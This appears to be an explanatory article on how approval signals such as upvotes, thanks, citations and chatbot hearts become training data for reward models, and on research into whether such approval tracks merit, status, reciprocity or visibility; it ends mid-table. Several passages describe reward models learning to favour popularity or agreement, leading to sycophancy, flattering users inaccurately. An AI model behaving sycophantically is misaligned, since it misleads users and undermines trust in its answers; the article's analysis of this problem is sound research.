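# What models learn when trained on gratitude, praise and social approval signals

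## What are approval signals, and how does a model learn from them?

An approval signal is any recorded act that shows people value something, such as a line of thanks at the end of a paper, praise in a chat, an upvote on a forum, a citation, a reviewer's score, or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. Developers of AI systems train on these records because nobody has written a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

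Training on approval signals rests on the assumption that what people approve of is good, which is often true. But a person may upvote an answer because it solved their problem, someone famous wrote it, the author once did them a favour, it was the only answer on the screen, or they already agreed with it. The click looks the same in every case, and it is an open question which of these a model learns from millions of clicks.

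### The main kinds of signal

| Signal | Who gives it | Is it public? | Cost to the giver | Who never gets the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks in a paper | The paper's authors | Yes, with names | A sentence | People who received help but never publish |
| Upvote or like | Users who came across the item | Usually the total, not the voters | One click | People who never saw the item or may not vote |
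| Citation | Authors of later papers | Yes, with names | A line, inside a paper that took months | Practitioners and students who use the work |
| Review score | A few assigned reviewers | At some venues, mostly without reviewers' names | Hours of reading | The rest of the field |
| Thumbs-up or heart for a chatbot | The user in the conversation | No | One tap | Other people whom the answer affects |
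| Choice between two answers | Paid annotators, or visitors to a comparison site | Seldom | A few minutes | Most of the model's eventual users |

The recipient of a signed, public signal can return it, so people may give one to win favour. A researcher thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, for example, knows whom to thank in her next paper. A private thumbs-up on a chatbot's message earns no favour, but the giver doesn't have to justify it to anyone and can reward an answer simply for being pleasant.

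The last column is easy to overlook because people who never had a chance to approve leave no trace in the data. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users may vote only after earning enough reputation, which they build by posting things that others vote for. Chatbots let any user give approval, but very few do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a message by holding a finger on it. About 0.1% of messages get one. The hearts cluster in emotional conversations with the bot, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to say a warm goodbye. Someone who wanted a tax rule explained and left once they had it will rarely appear in such data.

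People also approve and disapprove in words. *WildReward* (2026) takes real conversations with chatbots and uses a language model to classify each user's next message as positive, neutral or negative. About 86% of the neutral messages were new requests with no bearing on the previous answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) sorted such messages into four kinds of complaint and one kind of praise, then dropped the praise because they wanted to know whether feedback helps a model repair an answer. On real conversations, seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. These figures are approximate because another model judged the repairs, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators. A complaint often identifies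 the fault, but a model given praise such as "Thanks, perfect!" has to work out which property of the answer earned it.

### From signal to model

Training data made from approval usually consists of preference pairs, each with two items and a label recording which one people approved of more. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) is an early large-scale example. It gave each answer from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, with an extra point if the asker had accepted it. Two answers to the same question with different scores made a pair, yielding 5.8 million pairs. Another 1.1 million came from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes counted as better.

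A pair records only who won. To turn many such results into a score for each item, developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength r and lets the chance of winning depend on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

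The reward model supplies these scores for items it has never met. It is typically a language model whose last layer puts out a single number where an ordinary one would predict the next word. It reads a prompt with each of the two answers in turn, and training adjusts it to reduce

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over all pairs. If the model scores both answers equally the loss is 0.69; if it puts the chosen answer ahead by 2 the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts the rejected one ahead by 2 the loss is 2.13. Suppose now that raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 80% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the longer answer leads by log 4, or about 1.39, which is exactly the lead at which the formula gives 80%. So the reward model ends up reproducing how often people approved. Their reasons never enter the calculation. Nor does the truth of either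 answer: as Lambert notes, the chosen answer is only better than its rival, and both may be wrong.

The last step trains the policy, which is the chatbot itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the goal as maximising

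average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, base policy)

where the KL divergence measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from those of the model before this training. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A small β keeps the policy close to where it began, and a large one lets it go a long way in pursuit of reward.

Companies rarely rely on one reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and "do users like them" among the things its reward signals cover. An April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to these signals. Some signals apply to single messages rather than pairs. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million single messages, each marked 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't, after raising the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. A zero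 can mean that the user disliked the answer, but presumably far more often means that the user didn't bother to react.

### What approval can encode

Codidact, another network of question-and-answer sites, asks its users to vote for posts that are clear, interesting, well supported and, where they answer a question, correct. These criteria describe merit, or contribution, fairly well. Merit is what a piece of work or help did for others, and in principle it can be measured without asking who approved of it. The rules also tell users not to vote according to who posted something, which would reward status, the standing an author already has. Users should not vote for their friends, which would be reciprocity, approval in return for approval or favours, or vote to express a personal opinion, which would reward agreement. The rules don't cover visibility, meaning how many people saw a post and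 so had the chance to approve of it. It is hard to see how a rule could help, since voters can't correct for the people who never saw the post.

Reddit's official guidance asks users to upvote whatever contributes to the discussion, but users openly say that they upvote what they like or agree with. In *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, Lu (2026) showed 180 people a piece of family advice laid out as on Reddit and let them vote. Those who upvoted could then say whether they agreed with the advice, liked it, found it valuable, wanted to see more like it or wanted it to be more visible. Lu concludes that an upvote can mean many things, each to a degree that the click doesn't show. Agreement and liking matter most for chatbots, where the person voting is also the person the answer is about. Training on these votes can lead to sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users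 even when doing so is inaccurate.

An author's status can strongly affect how reviewers judge a paper. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, a 2026 study of finance and accounting papers, cites a field experiment by Huber and colleagues in which reviewers judged one finance manuscript. Of the reviewers who saw only an unknown author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 23% of those who saw only a Nobel laureate's name.

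Differences in visibility can make approval counts misleading even when every vote is honest. Suppose 10,000 people see item A and 1% approve, giving it 100 approvals, while 500 people see item B and 8% approve, giving it 40. Labelling the pair by counts makes A the winner, although B's approval rate is eight times A's. The StackExchange recipe above also ranks A higher, scoring it 7 against 5 for B, or 6 if the asker accepted B. The label also drops the margin, so 100 against 40 produces the same training example as 41 against 40. Over enough such pairs, the reward model will learn to favour whatever items like A have in common.

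Labelling by rate would make B the winner, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap with these numbers. But comparing rates is only reliable when each has enough viewers (one approval from twelve people is also 8%) and the audiences are similar. Perhaps B's 500 viewers were specialists who went looking for it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the same difficulty with chatbots. Medical experts ask more specialised questions, get answers full of jargon and also like jargon more, so a model trained on everyone's pooled votes can learn to treat jargon as better for all users when the votes partly reflect the experts' own preference.

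Websites seldom publish how many people saw each comment, so dataset builders look for substitutes. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, uses posting time. Earlier comments get more exposure, so Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. This rule is sensible, but if A is older than B in the example, it discards the pair, and B's better showing is lost. If A is newer and got its 10,000 viewers some other way, the rule keeps the pair with the wrong label. Reddit also shows scores while voting is still open, and a high score attracts more votes.

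### What goes with fame

Many preference pairs contain only text, without follower counts or affiliations, so a reward model trained on them has no direct measure of an author's fame. It can still learn features of the text that correlate with fame. *From Newborn to Impact*, a 2025 paper on predicting citations, lists author reputation, venue prestige, collaboration, topic popularity and writing quality among the factors associated with high citation counts. The topic and the quality of the writing are evident from the text. If well-known groups tend to work on fashionable subjects and publish polished prose, the model can lower its loss by rewarding fashion and polish. Its rewards for their style will then partly reflect approval that those groups received because of their names.

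*PreScience* (2026) gives some idea of how much information text can carry. Its citation predictor started with a paper's title and abstract. Adding the text of key references and of the authors' earlier papers improved its predictions, and then adding publication counts and other numbers about the authors' standing improved them by less. This is consistent with the text having already conveyed much of that standing, but also with standing mattering little for citations.

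Large language models may even be able to identify a paper's author. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a model a title, an abstract and five candidate authors from the same field. It ranked the true author first 42% of the time, against 11% for twenty graduate researchers. Random guessing would score 20%, which is a safer baseline than the researchers' oddly low score, based on about a hundred judgements. The model did about as well with junior authors as with senior ones, which suggests that it recognised a line of research more than a famous name. Unlike a reward model, it was given a shortlist of possible authors.

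Reputation can be linked to peer review ratings through both the authors' names and the manuscript itself. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) examined reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. It compared papers that were still anonymous in practice with papers whose public preprints made the authors easy to identify. Ratings rose with the authors' reputation in both groups, but more steeply when the authors were identifiable. The steeper rise suggests that the names themselves influenced ratings. Among anonymous papers, the rise must come through the manuscript, but ratings alone can't show whether it reflects better work or the topics and polish that accompany a reputation.

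### What would count as evidence of merit

Suppose a reward model's score is a × merit + b × popularity, and that in the training data the two always rise and fall together. Then only the sum a + b affects the loss. A model that scores only merit and one that scores only popularity fit the data equally well, and more data of the same sort will not separate them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use causal inference to state the general condition that data must contain every combination of two features to separate their effects. For approval, the data must include good work that few people noticed and poor work that many people liked.

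One way to create such cases is to change the name on a piece of work and keep the work the same. *Prestige over merit* (2025) did this with AI reviewers and found that identical manuscripts got lower quality scores in every field when they were attributed to less prestigious institutions. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and statistically fragile. A test like this can show that a model rewards status, but not that it rewards merit, because a reviewer that ignored names and graded on polish would also pass.

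Another way is to adjust for standing statistically. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* tests whether its model was just "a reader of title pages", and finds that the model's scores still helped predict publication after controlling for the authors' school, publication record and editorial experience. This counts in the model's favour, but the test was easy to pass because none of those characteristics predicted publication in the sample. Publication is also itself a form of approval, given by editors and referees.

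Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers to measure quality without relying on anyone's approval. They had a model damage sound answers while keeping them fluent, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. When one revision repaired the error and the other did not, the better answer was known in advance. For revisions by the large model, a strong AI judge chose the repaired answer only 54.6% of the time, barely above chance. The judge was a general-purpose model, not a reward model trained on votes, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of approval training. The same test would work on a reward model, because a fluent answer that deletes the wrong users can please a reader without helping them.

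## Do thanks and praise go to those who contribute most?

It is hard to check whether thanks match merit, because an acknowledgement is often the only record of someone's help. If a colleague's comment rescued a paper's argument, the acknowledgement may be the only public evidence that she read it. Researchers therefore need an independent way to measure what a helper did for other people. The best attempt so far is based on what happens to other people's work after the helper dies.

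### When a helpful scientist dies

Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, asked whether immunologists did worse work after losing a coauthor whom many papers had thanked. He took names from the acknowledgements of 50,541 articles in *The Journal of Immunology*, for decades the field's leading journal. He classed scientists as helpful if they ranked in the top 20% for mentions in any one year, which took three mentions in 1995. He classed them as productive if they ranked in the top 5% both for citations and for publications weighted by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

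In 1995 the correlation between mentions and citations was only 0.17, low enough to separate help from productivity. Oettl used "mavens" for helpful scientists with ordinary publication records and "lone wolves" for productive ones whom few people thanked. "All-stars" were both helpful and productive, and "nonstars" were neither.

| Type | Deaths | Average papers by death | Average mentions by death | Change in coauthors' output, relative to losing a nonstar |
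|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-star | 35 | 83 | 11.5 | −16% |
| Maven | 28 | 28 | 3.3 | −14% |
| Lone wolf | 17 | 59 | 1.9 | No clear change |
| Nonstar | 69 | 23 | 0.4 | Baseline |

The 149 scientists in the table died between 1978 and 2008. Oettl matched each with an immunologist who didn't die that year, but who had started publishing at about the same time and had similar numbers of coauthors, papers, citations and mentions. For every coauthor he then counted papers per year, weighted by impact factor, and left out any that included the scientist in question. Otherwise output would have fallen simply because the joint papers stopped. His model was roughly

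log(expected output) = pair + year + career stage + b × death + c × (death × type)

The pair term gives each combination of scientist and coauthor its own baseline, so the estimates depend on how a coauthor's output changed over time. The number c is the extra effect of losing a scientist of a given type instead of a nonstar. Because the model is logarithmic, this effect multiplies output by e^c. For all-stars, c was −0.175, and e^−0.175 is about 0.84, which gives the 16% fall.

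After helpful scientists died, their coauthors didn't publish noticeably fewer papers than the coauthors of nonstars. But their papers appeared in less prominent journals and drew fewer citations, by 22% after the death of an all-star and 27% after the death of a maven. Coauthors' weighted output fell by about 15% when the scientist who died had been thanked for criticism, advice and other intellectual help, and by 10% when the scientist had supplied materials such as cells or antibodies. For routine technical assistance the drop was 4%, which could easily be chance. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if scientists thank people for real help, since a laboratory can replace a technician more easily than a good critic.

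Status alone is unlikely to explain these results, though authors might also thank people because they are important. Oettl couldn't tell from the text which thanks were for help and which were for influence, but lone wolves also had high standing, and their coauthors suffered no detectable loss. Removing everyone who had served on the journal's editorial board barely changed the results. Leaving out the coauthors' articles in that journal reduced the falls to about 13% for all-stars and 12% for mavens.

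Connections are harder to rule out. Someone who reads everyone's drafts also tends to know who is working on what, so her death cuts off introductions and news as well as advice. *Helpful Behavior and the Durability of Collaborative Ties* (Samila, Oettl and Hasan, 2021) offers some evidence from 11,084 pairs of immunologists, some of which had lost a shared coauthor. Pairs that lost an unhelpful coauthor became 5 to 12 percentage points less likely to work together again than matched pairs that had lost nobody, while pairs that lost a helpful one kept working together. If authors mainly thanked people for holding groups together, one would expect the opposite. Samila and colleagues argue that helpful scientists make their coauthors more helpful, but helpful scientists may also choose agreeable collaborators to begin with.

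Oettl's evidence is thinner than its half a million yearly observations suggest. Mavens had on average little more than one extra mention in the journal than lone wolves over a whole career. Errors in sorting people on so few mentions would normally blur the difference between the types, which makes the size of the effect either impressive or a little suspicious. The standard errors also treat each pair as a separate case, although a typical maven had about forty coauthors who all lost the same person. Even on that basis the result for mavens was only just significant. (An earlier draft, Oettl's *Productivity and Helpfulness* (2008), classified 415 immunologists, so figures quoted from it may not match these.)

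### Help or connections?

Oettl measured what happened to other people's work. Most research on acknowledgements asks instead how well the people who receive the thanks do themselves.

Political scientists who are thanked in papers tend to do better than those who are not. *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact* (Danús, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026) used acknowledgements to map informal support in the field. The data covered 129,750 articles by around 86,000 authors, according to Reissman's *Want To Succeed in Academia?*, an account from the University of Pennsylvania, where several of the researchers work. Links through acknowledgements predicted publication success better than co-authorship did. About a quarter of the scholars were never thanked, and their citation scores were significantly lower, according to Times Higher Education's *Informal research ties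 'more important' than co-authorship* (2026). The disadvantage remained when the researchers compared scholars of similar gender, seniority, methods, region and institutional prestige.

Matching on prestige makes it unlikely that the result only reflects famous universities, but it can't remove differences in ability that the data don't capture. Someone who writes excellent papers, for example, probably gets more requests to read other people's. A scholar's own success also doesn't measure how much her help benefited the people who thanked her. She may have succeeded because she learned from reading drafts, because the people she helped returned the favour, or because more people knew her name and cited her. Sandra González-Bailón, one of the researchers, told Times Higher Education that putting energy into such relationships is worthwhile. That may be good advice, but matched comparisons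 don't establish that helping others caused the scholars' success.

Rose and Georg (2021), in *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics*, tested how much information thanks provide beyond a researcher's publication record. They collected 5,784 acknowledgement sections from six finance journals and tried to forecast each researcher's output over the next three years. Compared with a basic forecast, using recent output reduced the typical error by 15%, using the network of co-authors reduced it by 10%, and using the network of thanks reduced it by 12.5%. Using all three together reduced it by 18%. Thanks therefore carry some information that past publications don't, but we can't tell from a forecast whether that information reflects helpfulness, talent or connections, and Rose and Georg make no causal claim.

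They also looked for reciprocity, and found it in about 78% of the papers they could check, using a generous definition. A paper counted if it thanked a colleague from an author's own institution, someone who had written with one of the authors, or someone who thanked one of them in another paper. Only the last is an exchange of thanks, and it applied to 3,179 of 5,147 papers (62%). One match was enough for a paper to count, and the average paper thanked about eight people, so the share of individual thank-yous that were returned is probably much lower. The data do miss any thanks returned in other journals, though.

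Kusumegi and Sano (2021), in *Citations and gender diversity in reciprocal acknowledgement networks*, studied papers from PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals. They found more mutual thanks than chance would produce, judging by networks with the same number of people and links but with the links shuffled. On average, the second acknowledgement appeared about a year and a half after the first. Mutual thankers received more citations than other authors in most of the years and fields tested, and they cited other mutual thankers more than twice as often as other authors did.

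Very little of this was direct trading. Depending on the field, between 0.4% and 13% of the citations within the group were between two people who had thanked each other. The pattern looks more like a well-connected group than pairs exchanging favors. But shuffling the links also ignores subject matter, and people who work on the same problem have good reasons to read, thank and cite one another. Rose and Georg give another reason to doubt that exchange explains most thanks. Commenters in finance are usually more experienced than the authors they advise, and a senior professor has little to gain from a student's gratitude.

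### Whose help gets a mention?

*Who are the acknowledgees?* (Paul-Hus, Mongeon and colleagues, 2020) examined 878,250 acknowledgees in 291,167 papers from many fields. Acknowledgees who had published work of their own tended to hold higher academic positions than authors in general. Women made up an even smaller share of acknowledgees than of authors, and female authors thanked proportionally more women than male authors did.

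Counts like these can't show whether the women had helped less. Rose and Georg came closer by comparing researchers with similar experience, publications and citations. Over three years, a woman was thanked in about 19% fewer papers than a comparable man. Perhaps authors forget or undervalue women's help, in which case acknowledgements are an unfair record of it. Or authors may ask women for comments less often, or women may offer fewer. Then the record would be accurate, and the inequality would lie in who had the chance to help. The data are consistent with either explanation, so a model trained on the acknowledgements couldn't learn which is right.

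*Dissecting the Gender Divide* (Kusumegi, Acuña and Sano, 2025) finds that in 19,885 PLOS papers, women were more likely than men to be thanked in the acknowledgements instead of becoming authors when they had done the same broad kind of work. In papers where both men and women did hands-on investigation and analysis, about 70% of the men who did this work became authors, compared with 65% of the women. This seems to contradict Paul-Hus and colleagues, but they counted everyone, including senior colleagues whom authors thanked for comments, which may explain much of the difference.

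Highly cited researchers were also more likely than little-cited ones to become authors when both did the same kind of analysis, even when the highly cited researcher was a woman working with a less-cited man. High status can therefore get people thanked, but it can also keep them out of the acknowledgements because they become authors instead. A professor may be thanked for commenting on a draft, while a junior researcher gets the same thanks in place of authorship.

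Kusumegi and Sano give the example of Mary Tsingou, who programmed a famous physics simulation in the 1950s. The report lists her alongside Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam as having done the work, but names only the three men as its writers and thanks her for "efficient coding". Counting only mentions would give her the same credit as someone who made a casual suggestion.

Acknowledgement sections also contain text that isn't thanks. Paul-Hus and Desrochers (2019), in *Acknowledgements are not just thank you notes*, sorted 3,754 sentences by hand and found that more than 40% were funding statements, disclaimers and other formalities. The word "interpretation" appeared in a disclaimer 61% of the time, typically one stating that the funder had no role in interpreting the data. The 40% is probably too high for acknowledgements in general, because the researchers deliberately chose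 words common in such formalities and their database includes only acknowledgements that mention funding. Still, a program that treats every name or task in these sections as evidence of gratitude will make many mistakes.

### The Thanks button on Wikipedia

Wikipedia records both contributions and thanks. Since 2013, editors have been able to thank someone for an edit by clicking a link beside it. The public log lists who thanked whom and when, but not for which edit. Researchers can therefore compare thanks with the amount of editing, but they can't check whether the thanked edits were good.

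Few people use the thanks button, and Goel, Anderson and Zia (*Thanks for Stopping By*, 2019) found that just under 5% of editors in a group of larger languages gave 80% of the thanks. In most of the languages they studied, thanks generally went from less experienced editors to more experienced ones. Nemoto and Okada (*Wiki Thanks*, 2015) had found a similar pattern among the most active senders and recipients.

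Among Polish editors who received any thanks in a given year, the 20% with the most edits received about 49 on average, while the 20% with the fewest received 2.3. This gap may reflect merit, visibility or both, since each edit is another chance for someone to notice and thank its author. A hundred small corrections offer more of these chances than one well-researched article. The top editors are best placed to judge others' work, but Goel and colleagues found that the top 5% gave the fewest thanks relative to the number of edits they made, although they gave the most in total.

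How editors give thanks depends a good deal on local custom. Nemoto and Okada reported 1.4 thanks for every 100 edits on the German Wikipedia in July 2014, 0.8 on the English one and 0.16 on the Korean one. German edits are unlikely to have been nine times as helpful as Korean ones. In the year to June 2018, editors in three languages sent newcomers more than 10% of their appreciation, while editors in five others sent them less than 3%. These figures come from Global Voices' *Kittens, Baklava, and Bubble Tea* (2019), as cited in the slides *Fostering the benefits of gratitude*. The slides also suggest that effort matters, since editors send 43 times as many thanks as WikiLove messages, which require them to choose a picture and write a note.

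Thanks may also lead to later contributions, which then make the thanks seem justified. Goel and colleagues matched Polish editors who had just received thanks with others who had similar experience, edit counts and recent activity but had received none that day. The thanked editors averaged 9.6 edits the next day, compared with 5.7 for the others. Nemoto and Okada found that editing fell in the month after a thank-you, but they had no matched comparison group, and people probably tend to receive thanks during busy spells, after which activity drops anyway.

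Gallus (2016) tested a related kind of recognition by giving purely symbolic awards to Wikipedia editors at random. Newcomers who received one were more likely to keep editing, and the effect persisted over four quarters. Because the awards were random, they contained no information about merit. Yet anyone who saw only the winners and their later edits would conclude that the judges were good at picking committed editors. Being thanked could likewise account for some of the success of frequently thanked political scientists.

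Giving thanks has less obvious effects. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes an experiment that asked some editors to review other people's contributions and thank four of them. These editors didn't become clearly more active, or feel clearly better about their own contributions, than editors who did routine work instead. The lack of a clear benefit to the sender may help explain why most editors never send thanks.

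### Help that people take for granted

In everyday conversation, most small acts of help receive no thanks. Floyd and colleagues (2018), in *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, studied recordings of everyday life in eight languages from five continents. When people sought help or an object from someone and got it, they expressed gratitude only about one time in twenty, although English and Italian speakers did so somewhat more often. The researchers conclude that everyday cooperation relies on a shared understanding of what people owe one another.

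Most of these favours were small, and people surely give thanks more often when a colleague reads their manuscript. The finding still matters for training data because people normally say nothing after being helped, just as they normally leave chatbot messages without a heart. If people give thanks mainly when help exceeds their expectations, someone whose job is to help, and who does it reliably, may receive less recorded gratitude than an occasional volunteer.

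Power affects thanks too. In *Thanks, but No Thanks*, Anicich, Lee and Liu (2022) compared the acknowledgements in 1,272 academic articles and found that authors with less power expressed more gratitude. Junior authors may receive more help, so the researchers also ran an experiment with live online conversations to isolate the effect of power. Participants in the less powerful role felt and expressed more gratitude after a favour. This implies that a student will give more thanks than a head of department for the same favour, and it fits the upward flow of thanks on Wikipedia.

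### Teaching evaluations and later results

It is easier to test whether praise is deserved when the person giving it later does something measurable. Students rate their teachers at the end of a course, and their grades in the next course give some indication of how much they learned. This comparison is usually unreliable because keen students may seek out certain teachers. Two universities avoided the problem by assigning students to teachers at random.

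Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. Students there can't choose their professors for core courses, everyone in a course sits the same exams, and the follow-on courses are compulsory, so weak students can't avoid them. Professors whose students did unusually well in the introductory course received better evaluations, but those students tended to do worse in later, more advanced courses. Students of less experienced professors did better in the introductory course but worse in later ones than students of more experienced professors. The differences were small, with a professor one standard deviation better than average raising scores in the introductory course by about 0.05 standard deviations.

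In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan. They estimated each teacher's effectiveness from students' performance in later courses, and the more effective teachers received worse evaluations on average. Ratings also varied with the weather. They argue that students rate how much they enjoyed the course, and a demanding teacher makes them work harder now for a benefit that comes later. Ratings agreed better with effectiveness in classes with many high-ability students.

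Defenders of evaluations long relied on studies that compared several sections of the same course. Peter Cohen's 1981 review found a correlation of about 0.43 between a section's average teacher rating and its average exam result. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) reanalysed this literature and attributed such correlations largely to small studies and publication bias, because the large studies showed little or no relationship. Both reviews concern learning within the same course, so neither directly tests the finding about later results.

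In *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, Insler and colleagues (2021) studied randomly assigned instructors and separated scores on common exams, which a committee marked, from grades that the instructors awarded personally. Unlike in Carrell and West's study, instructors who raised exam scores also helped their students in the next course. Students whose instructors gave easy grades did worse in the next course, possibly because they got a false idea of how hard the subject was. Random assignment makes all three studies good at separating a teacher's effect from the students' prior ability. But they measure merit only by performance in later courses, so they can't show whether a popular teacher helped students in other ways, such as persuading them to stay in the field.

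## What do upvotes and likes measure, and what do models learn from them?

Voters on a website usually see how many people have already approved of an item, whereas students fill in teaching evaluations separately. Websites also often put popular items first. An early vote can therefore attract later ones, so a high total may depend a good deal on early luck. Separating luck from quality requires an experiment, because a real site doesn't show how the same item would have done with different early votes.

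### The same songs in parallel worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tracked downloads of the same 48 songs in separate groups of listeners. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned visitors to see either only the names of the bands and songs, or also how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. They split the visitors who saw download counts among eight "worlds", each with its own counts that started at zero.

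Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its share of downloads among the people who saw no download counts. This share is still a form of approval, since it reflects what people like when they choose alone. In the eight worlds, they measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs are equally popular and close to 1 when one song gets every download. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between pairs of worlds. A song with 2%, 5% and 9% of downloads in three worlds would score (3 + 7 + 4) / 3, or about 4.7 percentage points.

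The researchers ran the experiment twice. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and a song's share varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. The first experiment scattered the songs over a grid at random, while the second listed them in order of downloads. Inequality and unpredictability were higher in the second. The list made the counts harder to ignore, but it also put the leading songs at the top, where people may click on them regardless of their counts. So the increase could come from the counts, the songs' positions or both.

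Better songs still did better on average. The best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. If someone made preference pairs from these downloads, a pair with the best and the worst song would probably get the same label in every world, but two middling songs could easily get opposite labels in different worlds. Reddit's voting data come from only one world, so nobody can check which of its labels would have been different in another.

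Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the true popularity ranking of a set of songs and showed it to new visitors, 12,207 people in all. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the inverted ranking didn't sustain itself for the market as a whole. Listeners' own tastes evidently still had some effect, even when the counts were wrong.

### One random upvote

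Comments with high scores may attract more votes because people follow the crowd or because the comments are good. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran a five-month experiment on an unnamed news site that worked much like Reddit. They randomly gave some new comments an upvote, gave others a downvote and left the rest alone. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments. Compared with leaving a comment alone, a random upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote it and raised its final rating by 25% on average.

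Random downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but other users also upvoted the comments to correct their scores, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out. Herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, fun or general news.

The share of upvotes rose within groups of similar users, so at least part of the random votes' effect was a change in people's opinions. The random votes also attracted more voting, but the researchers found little evidence that they attracted a more positive set of voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could check this because they observed the same users many times.

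The site listed comments by time, so an extra vote couldn't move a comment up the page, as it can on Reddit. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments. A program upvoted, downvoted or ignored each one at random, with a delay of up to an hour, and recorded its score four days later. After subtracting the program's own vote, an upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5%. For comments, a downvote lowered the score by 37%, while an upvote had no clear effect.

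The two experiments agree about upvotes on some items but disagree about downvotes. One possible reason for the disagreement is ranking, since people who would have corrected a comment's score may never see it once it drops down the page. The Reddit averages are also rather fragile, because a few very high scores dominate them and different statistical tests gave different answers for upvoted comments.

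An effect of 10% to 25% matters most when two items are close in score. A lucky vote might raise a comment from 20 points to 25, putting it ahead of one with 22, but would rarely put it ahead of one with 60. The average hides some large effects, though. In Glenski and Weninger's data, a single upvote made a post 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points.

People may follow whatever number a site displays. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) asked people to choose between comments and showed some of them popularity scores, "expert" scores or both. A language model produced the expert scores by judging how constructive and kind each comment was. People who saw only popularity scores chose the comment with the better expert score 50.9% of the time, which is about chance. Those who saw both scores chose it 68.5% of the time. They may just have deferred to the expert score, as others had deferred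 to popularity, so the result doesn't show that their judgement improved.

### What kind of writing gets upvotes?

Experiments with random votes show how much luck matters, but not which qualities people reward. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026) used a language model to list the values in 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 Reddit communities (subreddits). They found 64 values in comments from 2016 and 72 in comments from 2022. Standard measures of helpful and friendly behaviour missed 82% of these values on average. But unpopular comments may have the same traits, so a list drawn only from popular comments can't establish which traits earned the upvotes.

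*The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) draws on 11 million posts made in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. It compares posts that scored in the top quarter for their subreddit that month with posts from the bottom half made in the same subreddit on the same day. The comparison covers about 813,000 posts.

The researchers first estimated each post's chance of success without looking at its wording. They used the age of the author's account and the author's record over two weeks in May, including how often the author posted, the average score, and how often moderators removed the posts. Within each subreddit they sorted posts into ten groups by this chance, so that they mostly compared authors with similar prospects. Their model was roughly

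log odds(high score) = group + day + hour + author's record + b × wording + c × (wording × newcomer)

where b is the effect of a feature of the wording and c is any extra effect it has for newcomers, meaning people whose accounts are less than 90 days old. The odds ratio e^b gives the change in the odds when a feature rises by one standard deviation. The last column below applies each ratio to a post that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a high score.

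| Feature | Odds ratio | Chance of a high score, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion instead of asking for narrow help | 1.43 | 32.3% |
| Easy to read | 1.40 | 31.8% |
| Hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" | 0.97 | 24.4% |
| Toxic language | 0.95 | 24.1% |
| Many conjunctions | 0.92 | 23.5% |
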